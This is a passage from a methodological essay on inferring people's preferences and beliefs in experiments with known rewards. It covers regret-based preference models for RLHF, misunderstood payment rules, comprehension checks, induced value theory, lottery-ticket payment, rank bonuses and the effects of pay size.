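|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | −2 | 47 | 45 − (−2 + 47) = 0 |
| Path B | −1 | 43 | 45 − (−1 + 43) = 3 |

Path B has a higher summed reward than path A, but also higher regret. Both models use noisy rationality to turn these differences into preference probabilities. With a rationality level of 1, someone who judges by summed reward prefers B 73% of the time, and someone who judges by regret prefers A 95% of the time.

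The 50 remaining participants gave 1,812 preferences, which regret predicted better than summed reward did. The average prediction error (cross-entropy, where lower is better) was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model gave people's choices a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward and 50% for guessing. Neither model's figure is high, partly because Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree. When two paths were compared at the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the one that improved the van's position more (p < 0.0001).

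The result could also have arisen if some participants remembered only that the van should reach the destination and avoid sheep. Both models assumed that participants used the exact rewards they had learned, but people with this rougher memory would also prefer paths that make progress, so their preferences would fit the regret model better than the summed-reward model. The survey would have given them some credit for their answer about the goal. The preferences show fairly clearly that people considered more than the rewards collected on the path, but less clearly that they took every coin and brick into account.

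The choice between the two models also affects what a researcher can learn about an unknown reward. Adding $2 to the reward for every move would make driving on ordinary road earn $1 instead of costing $1. The summed rewards of two paths of equal length would rise by the same amount, so preferences based on summed reward wouldn't change. But the best plan would now be to drive around forever. Knox and colleagues prove that, given unlimited preferences based on regret, a researcher can always recover a reward with the same best policies as the true one. They show that preferences based on summed reward don't guarantee this. With the real participants' preferences, both models led to nearly optimal driving when there was plenty of data, and the regret model did so more often when there was little.

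### Changing how people use a reward

If people can judge a path in either way, a researcher might be able to steer them towards the way the analysis assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the same delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They aimed to change how people used a reward to form preferences without changing the reward itself. Participants drove the van only while learning the game. The researchers analysed their judgements of the van's behaviour, so the study doesn't show how to get people to pursue a reward.

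The simplest method was to display the relevant number. One group saw each path's summed reward, and another saw each path's regret, which the screen called "opportunity cost". A third group saw only the paths. The researchers didn't tell anyone to use the numbers, but people's choices shifted strongly towards matching whichever number they saw. This method has little practical use, because a researcher who can calculate the numbers already knows the reward.

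The second method was training. Participants learned to work out either the "score so far" (summed reward) or the "biggest possible final score" (summed reward plus the most the van could still earn). For paths that start from the same square, the biggest possible final score gives the same ranking as regret. Participants calculated their score for several paths and got feedback. They then judged 18 practice pairs, with a worked example after the first six, feedback on the other twelve, and warnings about how not to choose. In the main task, they had to say which path had the higher score of the kind they had learned about, whereas the untrained group answered "Which path do you prefer?"

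For the third method, the researchers changed only the question. They asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage people to use summed reward, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage them to use regret.

The researchers also ran harder versions of the second and third methods. In one, people trained on the delivery game and then judged paths in a space game with different rewards. In the other, the delivery map had tunnels that sent the van to a random place. With tunnels, regret no longer matches the change in the van's prospects, so the researchers wrote a separate question for each. To encourage people to judge by the change in prospects, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

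The table compares each group with its control group. The percentages show how often people's choices agreed with a noise-free version of the target model. The last column shows whether planning with the reward an algorithm learned from those choices led to nearly optimal driving more often than in the control group.

| Method | Target | People (method / control) | Agreement, control → method | Shift in fit to target | Learned reward |
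|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Summed reward | 39 / 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | p < 0.01 | Better |
| Showing the number | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | p < 0.01 | Better |
| Training, same game | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | p < 0.01 | Worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | p < 0.01 | Better |
| Training, new game | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | p < 0.01 | Better |
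| Training, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | None | Better |
| Question only | Summed reward | 9 / 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | p < 0.05 | Better |
| Question only | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | Not significant | Better |
| Question only, with tunnels | Change in prospects | 10 / 10 | 67.8% → 69.4% | Not significant | Better |
| Question only, with tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% → 61.2% | Not significant | Mixed |

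Training people to use regret had no effect on how they judged paths in the new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a difficult calculation and then a second game tired people out. Those who trained on regret found it harder to concentrate than those who trained on summed reward (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale of difficulty), though 2.4 is near the "very easy" end of the scale. They also felt less able to work out the quantity they had been taught (4.6 against 6.0). The control group's judgements already matched regret 73% of the time, which may also have left less room for improvement.

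Changing the question had a weak effect. It produced a clear shift only towards summed reward, and only on the map without tunnels. With tunnels, the question about which path to start with moved people significantly towards regret, which it was not designed to do. The researchers had proposed several wordings and voted on them, so even people who know both models well can misjudge how others will understand a question.

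The learned reward got worse in only one case. Training had brought people's choices closer to summed reward, as intended, but summed reward can't reveal a constant that applies to every move. Getting people to fit the analyst's model doesn't help much if the model discards information the analyst needs. Pairs in which one path reaches the destination early help to reveal the constant, but this data set had few of them. When the researchers added 50 artificial preferences of this kind, the learned rewards improved.

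The significance levels overstate the certainty of the smaller experiments' results. The tests treated each preference as a separate observation, but ten people had supplied about 50 preferences each, so one unusual person could shift a tenth of the data. The experiments that displayed the numbers had around 40 people per group, which makes their results more reliable.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that a better grasp of the rewards played only a small part in the results of the training, because it should have improved the fit to both models, and each group mainly moved towards its own model. They acknowledge that the two effects may overlap. If they are broadly right, knowing someone's reward isn't enough to interpret their judgements, because the same person with the same reward can give different answers depending on what they think the question is.

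### When people misunderstand the payment rule

Economists often explain a reward by describing how they will pay for it, which adds another set of rules that people can misunderstand. One common procedure, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, asks sellers for the lowest price they would accept and then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the stated price, the seller receives the offer rather than the stated price. For someone holding a token worth exactly $2 to them, the best answer is $2. If they say $3 and the offer is $2.50, they miss a gain of 50 cents.

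*Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition* (Cason and Plott, 2014) used a task in which people's preferences were already known, and found that their answers failed to reveal them. Cason and Plott concluded that some participants had misunderstood how their answers led to outcomes. Many seemed to think they were in an ordinary auction, where the winner trades at the price they name. A seller who believes this has a good reason to ask for more than the item's $2 value. *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects* (Bull, Courty and colleagues, 2019) broadly replicated the result.

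A researcher who didn't know the token's value might take the high price as a sign that people become attached to what they own. Economists often find that sellers ask for more than buyers will pay, and Cason and Plott showed that misunderstanding can produce data that look like such attachment. But *Game Form Misconceptions Are Not Necessary …* reports an experiment that identified which participants understood the procedure, and concludes that sellers can ask for more than buyers will pay even without misunderstanding.

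Misunderstanding can also look like poor reasoning. In a two-player guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closer to two-thirds of the average wins. With only two players, the lower number always wins. If they pick 30 and 60, for example, the target is 30. Picking zero is therefore always safe, yet most people don't do it, and some researchers have concluded that people can't think strategically. *The control of game form recognition in experiments* instead looks for the explanation in the instructions and procedures.

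#### When more explanation makes answers worse

One might expect a fuller explanation of the payment rule to help. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found a case in which it did harm. They told students the probability p that a computer had picked a red urn instead of a blue one, then asked them to report that probability. A report of q gave a student the following chances of winning $8:

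- 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red
- 1 − q² if the urn was blue

Weighting these by p and 1 − p gives an overall chance of

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

which is highest when the report q equals the true probability p. If p is 0.8, an honest report gives an 84% chance of winning and a report of 0.7 gives 83%. Honesty is always best, but a small lie costs very little.

All the students learned that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning. About 60 of them also saw the exact chances for each possible report, and they gave false reports 41.5% of the time. Another group had a calculator that combined the two chances into one, and gave false reports 32.5% of the time. The group that saw no numbers did best, at 21.7%. (Only one of its 60 members asked to see the details of the payment rule afterwards.)

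The students who saw the numbers tended to report probabilities too close to 50%. One explained that a report of 50% gives a 75% chance of winning whichever urn it is. That is true, but when p is 0.8, a truthful report raises the overall chance of winning by 9 percentage points. Some students may have failed to combine the two chances correctly, and the calculator did remove the pull towards 50%. Others may have disliked having a low chance of winning with one of the urns, which would be a private motive that a clearer explanation wouldn't remove. The students' attitudes to risk in other choices didn't predict who gave false reports.

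Students in another group started without the numbers and saw them gradually through feedback after each round. False reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. The feedback drew attention to a payment rule that many people interpreted in an unhelpful way, even though practice with feedback is supposed to improve understanding. The *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirmed the bias towards 50% by reanalysing the original data, but this can't show whether new participants would behave the same way.

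Researchers shouldn't always hide the payment rule, though. Here, people could follow a simple instruction to be honest without knowing how the payment worked. But in the delivery game, the amounts are the reward, and a driver who doesn't know what brick costs can't plan a good route. Some researchers have also questioned whether elaborate payment rules are worth the trouble. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes a comparison by Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon, in which such rules did not always produce better data than simply asking people what they believed.

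### What a comprehension check should test

Asking about each rule separately can miss people who have replaced the reward with a simpler one. It helps to give people choices where the real reward and the likely simplifications lead to different answers. Suppose a participant in the delivery game first chooses between crossing two squares of brick, which costs $4, and taking a detour over six squares of ordinary road, which costs $6. They then choose between crossing four squares of brick, which costs $8, and taking the same detour.

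| What the participant goes by | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| The exact costs | Brick | Detour |
| "Avoid brick" | Detour | Detour |
| "Take the shortest route" | Brick | Brick |

Apart from lucky guessers, only people who weigh the costs get both right. Knox and colleagues' survey included a similar question, about whether entering the brick area is ever a good choice. That question would identify people who always avoid brick but not those who always take the shortest route.

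Participants should also have to use the payment rule, since agreeing with a statement about it proves little. The students in the urn experiment had all read that accuracy was best. Danz and colleagues propose testing whether people answer more truthfully when they know the details of a payment rule, and whether most people pick the best option when they see only the payments, without the question about beliefs. The rule they examined, which other researchers had designed and many already used, failed both tests.

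The timing and difficulty of the check also matter. In the training experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, everyone in the summed-reward group did equally well on the last six practice pairs, so their scores couldn't predict who would apply the rule later. In the regret group, practice scores varied but had no clear relation to later choices (a correlation of −0.14 among ten people). A harder check, repeated after the main task and set in the game that the researcher will analyse, would better test whether people still remembered the reward during the main task.

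Researchers also need to check understanding separately from the behaviour they want to explain. Knox and colleagues removed people who preferred hitting a sheep, on the grounds that they had misunderstood or weren't paying attention, but someone might have understood and wanted to see the van hit a sheep. Removing these people is reasonable for comparing two models of preference. A researcher measuring people's mistakes, however, would be throwing out some of the largest ones, and the remaining participants would look more rational than people are.

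Removing people can also make groups harder to compare. In the training experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed 9 of 19 people from the control group, 9 of 19 from the summed-reward group, and only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The regret training may have taught the rules of the game better, or the difference may be luck. Either way, the people who remained in each group had been selected differently. In the experiment that changed only the question, 33 of 60 people failed the checks. The researchers ended up with nine people per group because they couldn't find a tenth for one group before the pool of available people might have changed.

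Even a very good comprehension check tests only what people know. A participant can tick "to maximize profit" and choose correctly between brick and road without caring how much money an imaginary van makes.

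## Paying people by their score

The simplest way to make someone care about an imaginary van's profit is to let them keep some of it. The economist Vernon Smith built a theory of laboratory experiments on this idea and called it induced value theory in *Experimental economics* (Smith, 1976). An induced value is a preference that a researcher creates by paying people according to a stated rule.

Suppose a researcher sets up a market in useless tokens and promises one buyer $5 minus the price of each token they buy. The buyer gains $1 by buying at $4 and loses $1 by buying at $6, so a token is worth $5 to them. Smith (1980) pointed out in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* that company shares work the same way, since nobody would want a share that gave no claim on the company's earnings or assets.

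Because researchers choose the tokens' values, they can calculate how much traders could gain and compare it with what they do gain. Cox and Sadiraj, in *Incentives*, report that traders in double auctions, a common type of market, capture close to 100% of the possible gains within a few rounds. Payment evidently makes people care enough about otherwise worthless tokens for these markets to work.

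### What the payment has to do

Smith's theory puts four conditions on the payment. The first dates from 1976. Smith added the other three in 1982 and credited them to another economist, Louis Wilde.

People must always want more of whatever the researcher pays them in, a condition that Smith called nonsatiation. The condition fails if someone feels they have earned enough and starts doing as they like. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, writes M(a) for the money that action a earns and u for the person's value for money. If u always rises with M, the action with the highest M(a) also has the highest u(M(a)). People who like money to different degrees should therefore make the same choices, so the researcher doesn't need to know how much anyone likes it.

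The payment must also depend on what people do, in a way that they know and understand, which economists call saliency. A flat fee isn't salient, however large it is. The drivers in Knox and colleagues' delivery game got $5 regardless of how they played, so they had no financial reason to resist private motives.

Dominance requires the payment to outweigh people's other motives, including avoiding effort and boredom and satisfying curiosity. This depends on how much more the best action pays than an easier one. Suppose the delivery game paid 1 cent per dollar of the van's profit. Reaching the destination would earn the driver about 50 cents, but a careful route might make only $3 more profit than an obvious one, earning the driver an extra 3 cents. If the driver would want 5 cents for the half-minute of thought it takes to find the careful route, they won't bother. At 10 cents per dollar,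 the careful route would earn an extra 30 cents and be worth the trouble.

Researchers can also pay people for the effort a particular action takes. In some of Smith's markets, traders received 5 cents per trade on top of their profit. Without this payment, they might not have bothered to call out a price for a trade that earned almost nothing.

The last condition, privacy, is that people see only their own payments. This guards against choices driven by fairness, generosity, envy or the wish to come first. Cox and Sadiraj describe a market in which every buyer has the same value for a token and every seller has the same cost. If five buyers would each pay up to $10 for one token and eight sellers each have one that costs them $4, competition should push the price down to about $4 and give the buyers nearly all the gains. These markets worked efficiently when traders knew only their own values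 or costs and earned small commissions. When everyone's values and costs were made public, prices moved more slowly towards the predicted level, apparently because people cared about how the gains were shared.

Even when a researcher meets all four conditions, some uncertainty about the pursued reward remains. Smith called this a "principle of indeterminacy". The researcher knows what an action pays, which is its gross value, but not its net value, because nobody can observe how much of a burden the thinking and acting were to the person. Smith thought that good design could make the problem small enough to ignore in many experiments. Methods that infer beliefs are more vulnerable to it than markets, because they often rely on choices between options of similar value, where a small unobserved burden can decide the choice.

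### When the score depends on chance

Nonsatiation implies that people prefer $50 to $40, but it doesn't determine whether they prefer $40 for certain to a gamble that pays $50 on average.

Suppose each point pays $1, and a participant values a payment of x dollars at √x. The participant always prefers more money, but each extra dollar adds less value than the one before. They choose between a sure 40 points and an even chance of 100 points or nothing.

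| | Average points | Average value if each point pays $1 | Chance of winning if each point is a 1% chance of one prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points for certain | 40 | √40 ≈ 6.3 | 40% |
| Even chance of 100 points or nothing | 50 | ½√100 + ½√0 = 5.0 | 50% |

When points earn money, the participant takes the sure 40 points, although the gamble is worth 10 more on average. Economists call such a person risk-averse, and call someone who always chooses the option with the higher average risk-neutral.

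Anyone trying to infer beliefs from choices can therefore mistake a participant's attitude to risk for pessimism. Suppose the participant has to judge the chance of winning the gamble for themselves, and takes the sure 40. An analyst who assumes that people maximise expected points will conclude that they put the chance below 40%. But someone who values money as this participant does would take the sure 40 if they put the chance anywhere below 63%.

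The calculation leaves out the person's other wealth. If the same person had $10,000 in savings and took the square root of their total wealth, they would accept the gamble, because the curve is almost straight over such a small range. Yet people in laboratories are often cautious about small sums, so a smoothly curved value for total wealth is unlikely to be the whole explanation, which matters for the standard remedy.

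### Paying in lottery tickets

The remedy is binary lottery payment, in which points are chances to win one fixed prize. In the last column of the table, the sure 40 points give a 40% chance of the prize and the gamble gives a 50% chance, so anyone who wants the prize should now gamble.

The argument doesn't depend on the square root. Let U(prize) and U(nothing) be the person's values for the two possible outcomes, and p the chance of winning. The expected value is

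p × U(prize) + (1 − p) × U(nothing) = U(nothing) + p × [U(prize) − U(nothing)]

There are only two outcomes, so the bracket is a fixed positive number, however the person values the sums between them. Expected utility therefore rises linearly with p. Doubling the number of tickets doubles what they add, so anyone who maximises expected utility does best by maximising expected points.

The statistician Cedric Smith proposed the idea in 1961, and Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf used it in bargaining experiments in 1979. Joyce Berg and colleagues extended it in 1986 so that researchers could create any attitude to risk they chose. *On the Performance of the Lottery Procedure for Controlling Risk Preferences* (Berg, Rietz and Dickhaut, 2008) gives an example in which people earn up to 2 "francs" and their chance of winning is (francs/2)². A sure 1 franc gives a 25% chance of winning, while an even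 chance of 2 francs or none gives a 50% chance, so even a very cautious person has a reason to gamble with francs.

In the interview with Shah, Filan suggested paying participants in lottery tickets to make known-reward tasks more realistic. Two tickets are exactly twice as good as one, so a researcher who pays in tickets knows which outcome a participant prefers and by how much. Shah was delighted to learn of a way around the problem that people don't value each extra dollar equally.

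Tickets have another advantage for methods that need each person to do many tasks. Having already earned $50 may change how someone feels about the next $10, but ten more tickets should be worth the same to a person however many they already hold.

Filan also pointed out that a researcher has a limited number of tickets to give out. The chance of winning can't exceed 100%, so once a participant holds every ticket, further points add nothing. To avoid this in a long task, the researcher has to make each point add only a very small chance of winning. The payment then stays linear, but it may be too weak an incentive to outweigh boredom.

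#### Evidence from auctions

Berg and colleagues pooled three studies of auctions in which four people each submitted a sealed bid and the highest bidder paid their bid. Each bidder had a private value between 0 and 1,000. If everyone is risk-neutral, the best bid is three-quarters of one's value, or 600 for a value of 800. A risk-averse bidder bids more, accepting a smaller profit for a better chance of winning.

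People paid in dollars did bid too much, and by a larger amount when their value was higher. If caution about money caused this, paying them in lottery tickets should stop the overbidding from growing with value. The table shows how much the overbidding grew for each extra 100 points of value, an increase that would be zero for risk-neutral bidders.

| Payment and previous experience | Growth in overbidding per 100 points of value |
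|---|---|
| Dollars | 10.7 |
| Tickets, after auctions paid in dollars | 11.0 |
| Tickets, no previous auctions | 5.4 |
| Tickets, after other auctions paid in tickets | 0.7 |
| Tickets, after a simpler kind of auction paid in tickets | −1.1 |

Tickets had no visible effect on people who had already formed habits under dollar payments. They halved the slope for beginners and removed it for people who had practised with tickets. In the simpler auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is always best and people can learn about the tickets without also working out a strategy. These results suggest that a known-reward study should start with tickets and keep using them.

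The tickets were supposed to remove only the effect of attitudes to risk. Some people also enjoy winning an auction whatever profit they make, which would lead them to overbid even when their value is low. Berg and colleagues expected this part of the overbidding to remain, since these people would still enjoy winning when the profit was paid in tickets.

Overbidding also cost bidders little. If the other three bidders all bid three-quarters of their values, someone with a value of 800 who bids 650 instead of 600 gives up less than 5% of their expected profit. The economist Glenn Harrison criticised auction experiments on these grounds in 1989. If a mistake costs almost nothing, dominance fails and we can infer little about attitudes to risk from the bids.

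Choices between pairs of bets avoid the complications of an auction. In the 1986 experiments, both bets in a pair had the same average payoff, but one was riskier. Participants whose tickets were meant to make them risk-seeking nearly always chose the riskier bet, and those meant to be risk-averse mostly chose the safer one. This shows that tickets can push people's choices in a chosen direction, but making people neutral about risk is a harder test of the method.

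#### The dispute over risk neutrality

In *Money Does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior*, Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink paid one group in lottery tickets and another in money. Both groups chose between gambles and put values on them. The group paid in tickets departed further from risk neutrality. The difference grew when participants could easily look up each gamble's average payoff, so difficult arithmetic is unlikely to have caused it.

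Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2013), in *Inducing risk neutral preferences with binary lotteries*, replied with a much simpler test that removed as many extra assumptions as they could. Many earlier experiments had relied on such assumptions, for example that bidders in an auction respond to each other as theory predicts, and if any of them was wrong, the tickets could appear not to work. Participants in the new test were generally risk-averse about money, and paying them in tickets produced a statistically significant shift towards risk neutrality, including when they made several choices and the researchers picked one to pay.

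Kirchkamp, Oechssler and Sofianos (2021), in *The binary lottery procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, used two standard tests of attitudes to risk and found that, depending on the test, fewer than half of participants behaved as if they were risk-neutral. This is compatible with Harrison and colleagues' result, because the average can move towards neutrality without most people reaching it. Harrison and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with that of Selten and colleagues, who found movement away from neutrality.

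The mathematics of lottery tickets is sound, so the problem must be its assumptions about people. Participants have to see that a 50% chance of 100 tickets is exactly as good as 50 tickets for certain, and many may not combine the two stages of chance this way. They may also be cautious for reasons unrelated to the value of money. Someone who hates seeing a zero on the screen will avoid gambles whether the points stand for dollars or tickets.

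Paying in lottery tickets is therefore sensible, but it can't be relied on to make people maximise expected points. Berg and colleagues mention an alternative, which is to measure people's attitudes to risk and allow for them in the analysis. A known-reward study could do both, by paying in tickets and including a few gambles with stated odds. Beliefs about the odds can't explain any caution people still show in those gambles, so the researcher can use it to estimate how far each person departs from maximising expected points.

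### A linear bonus and a bonus for the top 50

Two recent studies show that the formula for turning points into money matters a lot. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) compared people's choices with those of language models. They paid 110 people £0.75 each for a task that took about five minutes. Participants could also win a £0.50 bonus, and their chance of winning rose linearly with their points, a method called binary lottery payment. They knew that more points meant a better chance.

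Each participant faced one of four tasks and chose between the same two options 100 times. Nobody told them the odds, but after every choice they saw what both options had paid.

| First option | Second option | Better on average | How often people chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | +1 (90%) or −10 (10%) | First, by 0.1 | 29% |
| Always 0 | −1 (90%) or +10 (10%) | Second, by 0.1 | 28% |
| 6 or 0 (even chance) | 8 or 0, paying out in the same rounds as the first | Second, by 1 | 91% |
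| 6 or 0 (even chance) | 9 or 0, paying out when the first doesn't | Second, by 1.5 | 65% |

In the two tasks with a rare large gain or loss, people usually chose the worse option. A researcher who trusts that the payment made people pursue a higher score could infer that they were underestimating rare events, which is how Horowitz and Plonsky describe the behaviour. The researcher should first check whether private motives could explain the choices.

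The incentive in those two tasks was weak. In the first, someone who took the risky option every time would lose only about 10 points on average. If the bonus formula covered every possible total, from −1,000 to 100, losing those points would reduce the chance of winning the bonus by less than one percentage point. That reduction is worth under half a penny, and boredom could easily outweigh it.

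Boredom doesn't explain the pattern, though. A participant who wanted excitement would choose the risky option in both tasks, but people mostly took it in the first and avoided it in the second. A general dislike of risk doesn't explain it either, for the same reason. Carelessness would bring the better option's share down towards 50%, but it fell below 30%. People also chose the better option 91% of the time when it never paid less than the other, so they were evidently paying attention to the points. The best explanation is still that people misjudged rare events. The second task makes this more convincing, because with only the first, the researchers couldn't have ruled out a taste for gambling.

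In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) awarded bonuses by rank instead. To train a language model to predict individuals' behaviour, they collected choices from 601 people, who each did six of twelve tasks. Everyone received £5. After collecting the data, the researchers drew one of nine tasks at random and paid a £3 bonus to the 50 people who scored best on it. About 300 people had done each task, so roughly one in six of those eligible won.

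#### Why a ranking can reward bad gambles

A participant who wants a ranking bonus has to maximise their chance of finishing in the top 50, which isn't the same as maximising their expected score. Suppose 300 people each choose between a safe strategy that scores 60 and a risky one that has a 30% chance of scoring 100 and otherwise scores 20, for an average of 44.

If everyone plays safe, they all tie on 60, and drawing lots gives each person a 17% chance of the bonus. One person who switches to the risky strategy raises their own chance to 30%. If everyone switches, about 90 people score 100 and compete for the 50 bonuses. Each person's chance is then back to 17%, and the average score has fallen from 60 to 44. Nobody gains by returning to the safe strategy, because a score of 60 no longer wins anything.

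With a linear bonus in which each point adds 1% to the chance of winning, the safe strategy would give a 60% chance and the risky one 44%, so everyone would play safe.

Rankings don't always encourage risk. If 250 of the 300 people won a bonus, the best plan would be to avoid a very low score. Even with 50 bonuses, someone who expects to finish well inside the top 50 should protect their lead while others gamble. The same payment rule therefore gives people different goals, depending on how well they think they are doing and what score they think will be enough. An analyst would have to know those beliefs before inferring any others from people's choices.

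In one task in Asano and colleagues' study, participants chose between two gambles twenty times, and the program played out one of the chosen gambles at the end. Because a single draw could decide who ranked highly, a person who knew about the ranking and wanted the £3 had good reason to choose gambles with large top prizes, whatever their average payoff.

Ranking people also brings back the rivalry that privacy is supposed to remove. Cox and Sadiraj describe experiments from the 1960s in which Lawrence Fouraker and Sidney Siegel had people act as competing firms. When participants didn't know their rivals' profits, they behaved much as people who cared only about their own profit would. In another version, the person with the larger profit in each pair received a bonus, and participants' behaviour then fitted fierce competition, in which both firms earn less.

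The ranking probably distorted Asano and colleagues' data less than these examples suggest, because the bonus was small and gave people little reason to take bad gambles. The £150 averaged 25p per person across all 601 people. Doing an average job on any one task was worth about 6p, since the task had a one-in-nine chance of being drawn and about one person in six would win. However, the bonus may also have been too small to keep people from getting bored.

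Asano and colleagues introduced the bonus to maintain motivation, and they wanted to predict choices rather than explain them. That doesn't require participants to maximise expected points. Anyone who reused the data to infer beliefs would have to assume that they do, and the payment rule doesn't support that assumption.

### More effort and better choices

Experimenters can raise the pay if weak payment lets private motives influence people's choices. Higher pay can make people try harder, but this improves a choice only when lack of effort was the problem.

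Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 studies of paying people by their performance in 1999. By Cox and Sadiraj's count, 22 found that pay improved average performance, 28 found no effect, and 9 found that it made performance worse. The other 15 fit none of these groups. A later review by Ralph Hertwig and Andreas Ortmann found that the improvements came mainly from studies of individual judgements and decisions, while the studies with no effect were mostly of games and markets.

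Smith and James Walker reported in 1993 that larger payments made people's responses less variable, an effect that averages can hide. In the noisy rationality model, pay increases k, the weight on the score, relative to the noise σ, so people's choices cluster more tightly around whatever they believe is best. If their belief is wrong, they make the same mistake more consistently, which helps a researcher learn what they believe.

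Larger payments sometimes change behaviour a lot. Amnon Rapoport and colleagues ran a game in which three players took turns deciding whether to stop and take most of a pot of money or let it grow. If nobody stopped, everyone got nothing. A selfish player who reasons backwards from the end should stop on the first turn. Only 2.6% of the later games ended on the first turn when the largest possible payment was $25.60, compared with 72% when it was $2,560.

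Higher pay brought behaviour nearer to the theoretical prediction, but every group that stopped at once gave up a chance to share in a much bigger pot. We can't tell from the choices alone whether higher pay changed people's reasoning or their motives. They might have reasoned better, or they might have become less willing to trust each other with large sums.

Motives are the more natural explanation in another well-known game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Rejecting $1 out of $10 is a cheap way to punish a mean offer, but rejecting the same share of a very large sum is expensive. Steffen Andersen and colleagues found that people rejected low offers less often when the sums were very large. People don't need to think harder to see that a rejected offer pays nothing, so it seems the money came to outweigh pride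 and fairness, as dominance requires.

Separating effort from the quality of choices requires measuring both, as Benjamin Enke and colleagues did in their 2023 study, *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong, such as ones where they tend to ignore how common something is or let an irrelevant number pull their estimate towards it. Some students were offered nothing for a good answer, some an ordinary laboratory payment, and others more than a month's income.

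Students took about 40% longer to respond when offered the highest payments, so they were clearly trying harder. Their answers improved only slightly or not at all, and the money didn't come close to removing the bias in any of the tasks. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to infer how people think, because it suggests that at least some systematic mistakes in laboratory tasks reflect people's actual reasoning, and that researchers will still observe them without offering enormous payments.

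Effort also does little for people who are confident in a wrong idea of the task. Cox and Sadiraj note that a larger payment may lead a lazy or distracted participant to read the rules properly, but it gives someone who wrongly believes they understand the rules no reason to do so. For example, a seller who mistakes Cason and Plott's token-selling task for an ordinary auction will just pursue the wrong strategy more carefully.

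Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024), in *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*, tested different payments in this task as part of a set of experiments with over 3,800 people. They varied whether participants would be paid for every round or only one, and whether the payment was certain, a matter of chance, or imaginary. None of this changed how far people's prices were from the true value. People set more accurate prices when the card they were selling had a higher stated value, and less accurate ones when the range of possible offers was wider.

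Real payments did not make people more accurate than imaginary ones, which suggests that money wasn't driving accuracy. The amounts shown on the screen mattered more than whether anyone would pay them, so Drichoutis and colleagues advise researchers to give more weight to how they present a choice. But the tasks were easy for an attentive person, and the researchers had excluded people who rushed or failed both attention checks, so those who remained may have been willing to try without the money.

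The method of payment did matter in another of their experiments, where people chose between gambles. Participants who knew that every choice would count towards their earnings chose more safely when all the options were risky. This is a practical problem for known-reward methods, which often need dozens of choices from each person. Paying for one randomly selected choice avoids the problem but weakens the incentive. With 50 choices, a difference of $10 in one of them is worth only 20 cents on average.

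### Comparing two levels of pay

Since pay affects private motives and mistakes differently, a researcher could vary it on purpose. In the earlier example of the short path with the pit and the safe path, a participant might believe that the safe path scores d more points on average, but also find long walks tedious and be willing to pay c pence to avoid this one. The log odds of taking the safe path are then (d − c)/σ if each point earns 1p, and (10d − c)/σ if each point earns 10p.

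Suppose the participant takes the safe path half the time at the lower rate and 90% of the time at the higher rate. The first result means that c equals d. The second means that 9d/σ is about 2.2, so d is about a quarter of σ. This person thinks the safe path is better, but at 1p per point their dislike of walking exactly cancels that advantage. A researcher who used only the lower rate and ignored private motives would have concluded that the participant thought the paths equally good.

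The extra effort that comes with high pay can bias this estimate. If the participant is half as noisy at the higher rate, the true d is half the calculated value. The researcher would still be right about which path the participant thinks is better.

More seriously, pay may change the private motives themselves. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found a case of this in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000). They gave Israeli students 50 questions like those in IQ tests. Every student received a flat fee, and some also earned money for each correct answer.

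| Extra payment per correct answer | Average number correct, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 28 |
| 0.1 shekels | 23 |
| 1 shekel | 35 |
| 3 shekels | 34 |

A tiny payment produced worse results than no payment. One explanation is that students without a bonus treated the test as a challenge, or as something they had agreed to do properly, while those who earned a tenth of a shekel per answer treated it as badly paid work. A full shekel made up for any lost interest, and tripling it did not improve results further.

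In Smith's theory, a researcher can increase k, the weight on the score, without changing the private motives. In this experiment, raising k slightly above zero seems to have removed a private motive that had been stronger than the incentive from the payment. Comparing two pay levels would give the wrong result here, because c would differ between the two equations. Comparing two substantial rates of pay should be safer than comparing a paid group with an unpaid one, since the students paid at 1 and 3 shekels performed almost identically.

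Gneezy's *Experimental methods* (2026) makes this interaction part of a wider criticism of economists' rules about payment. The field's leading specialist journal considers only experiments with incentives, and Gneezy thinks many economists regard money as both necessary and sufficient for good performance. Small payments can undermine people's own motivation, very large ones can make them "choke under pressure", and complicated payment rules can confuse them. Gneezy doesn't want to abandon incentives, and credits the field's strict methods with helping economic experiments replicate more often than psychological ones (61% against 36%). Gneezy proposes deciding case by case whether payment helps.

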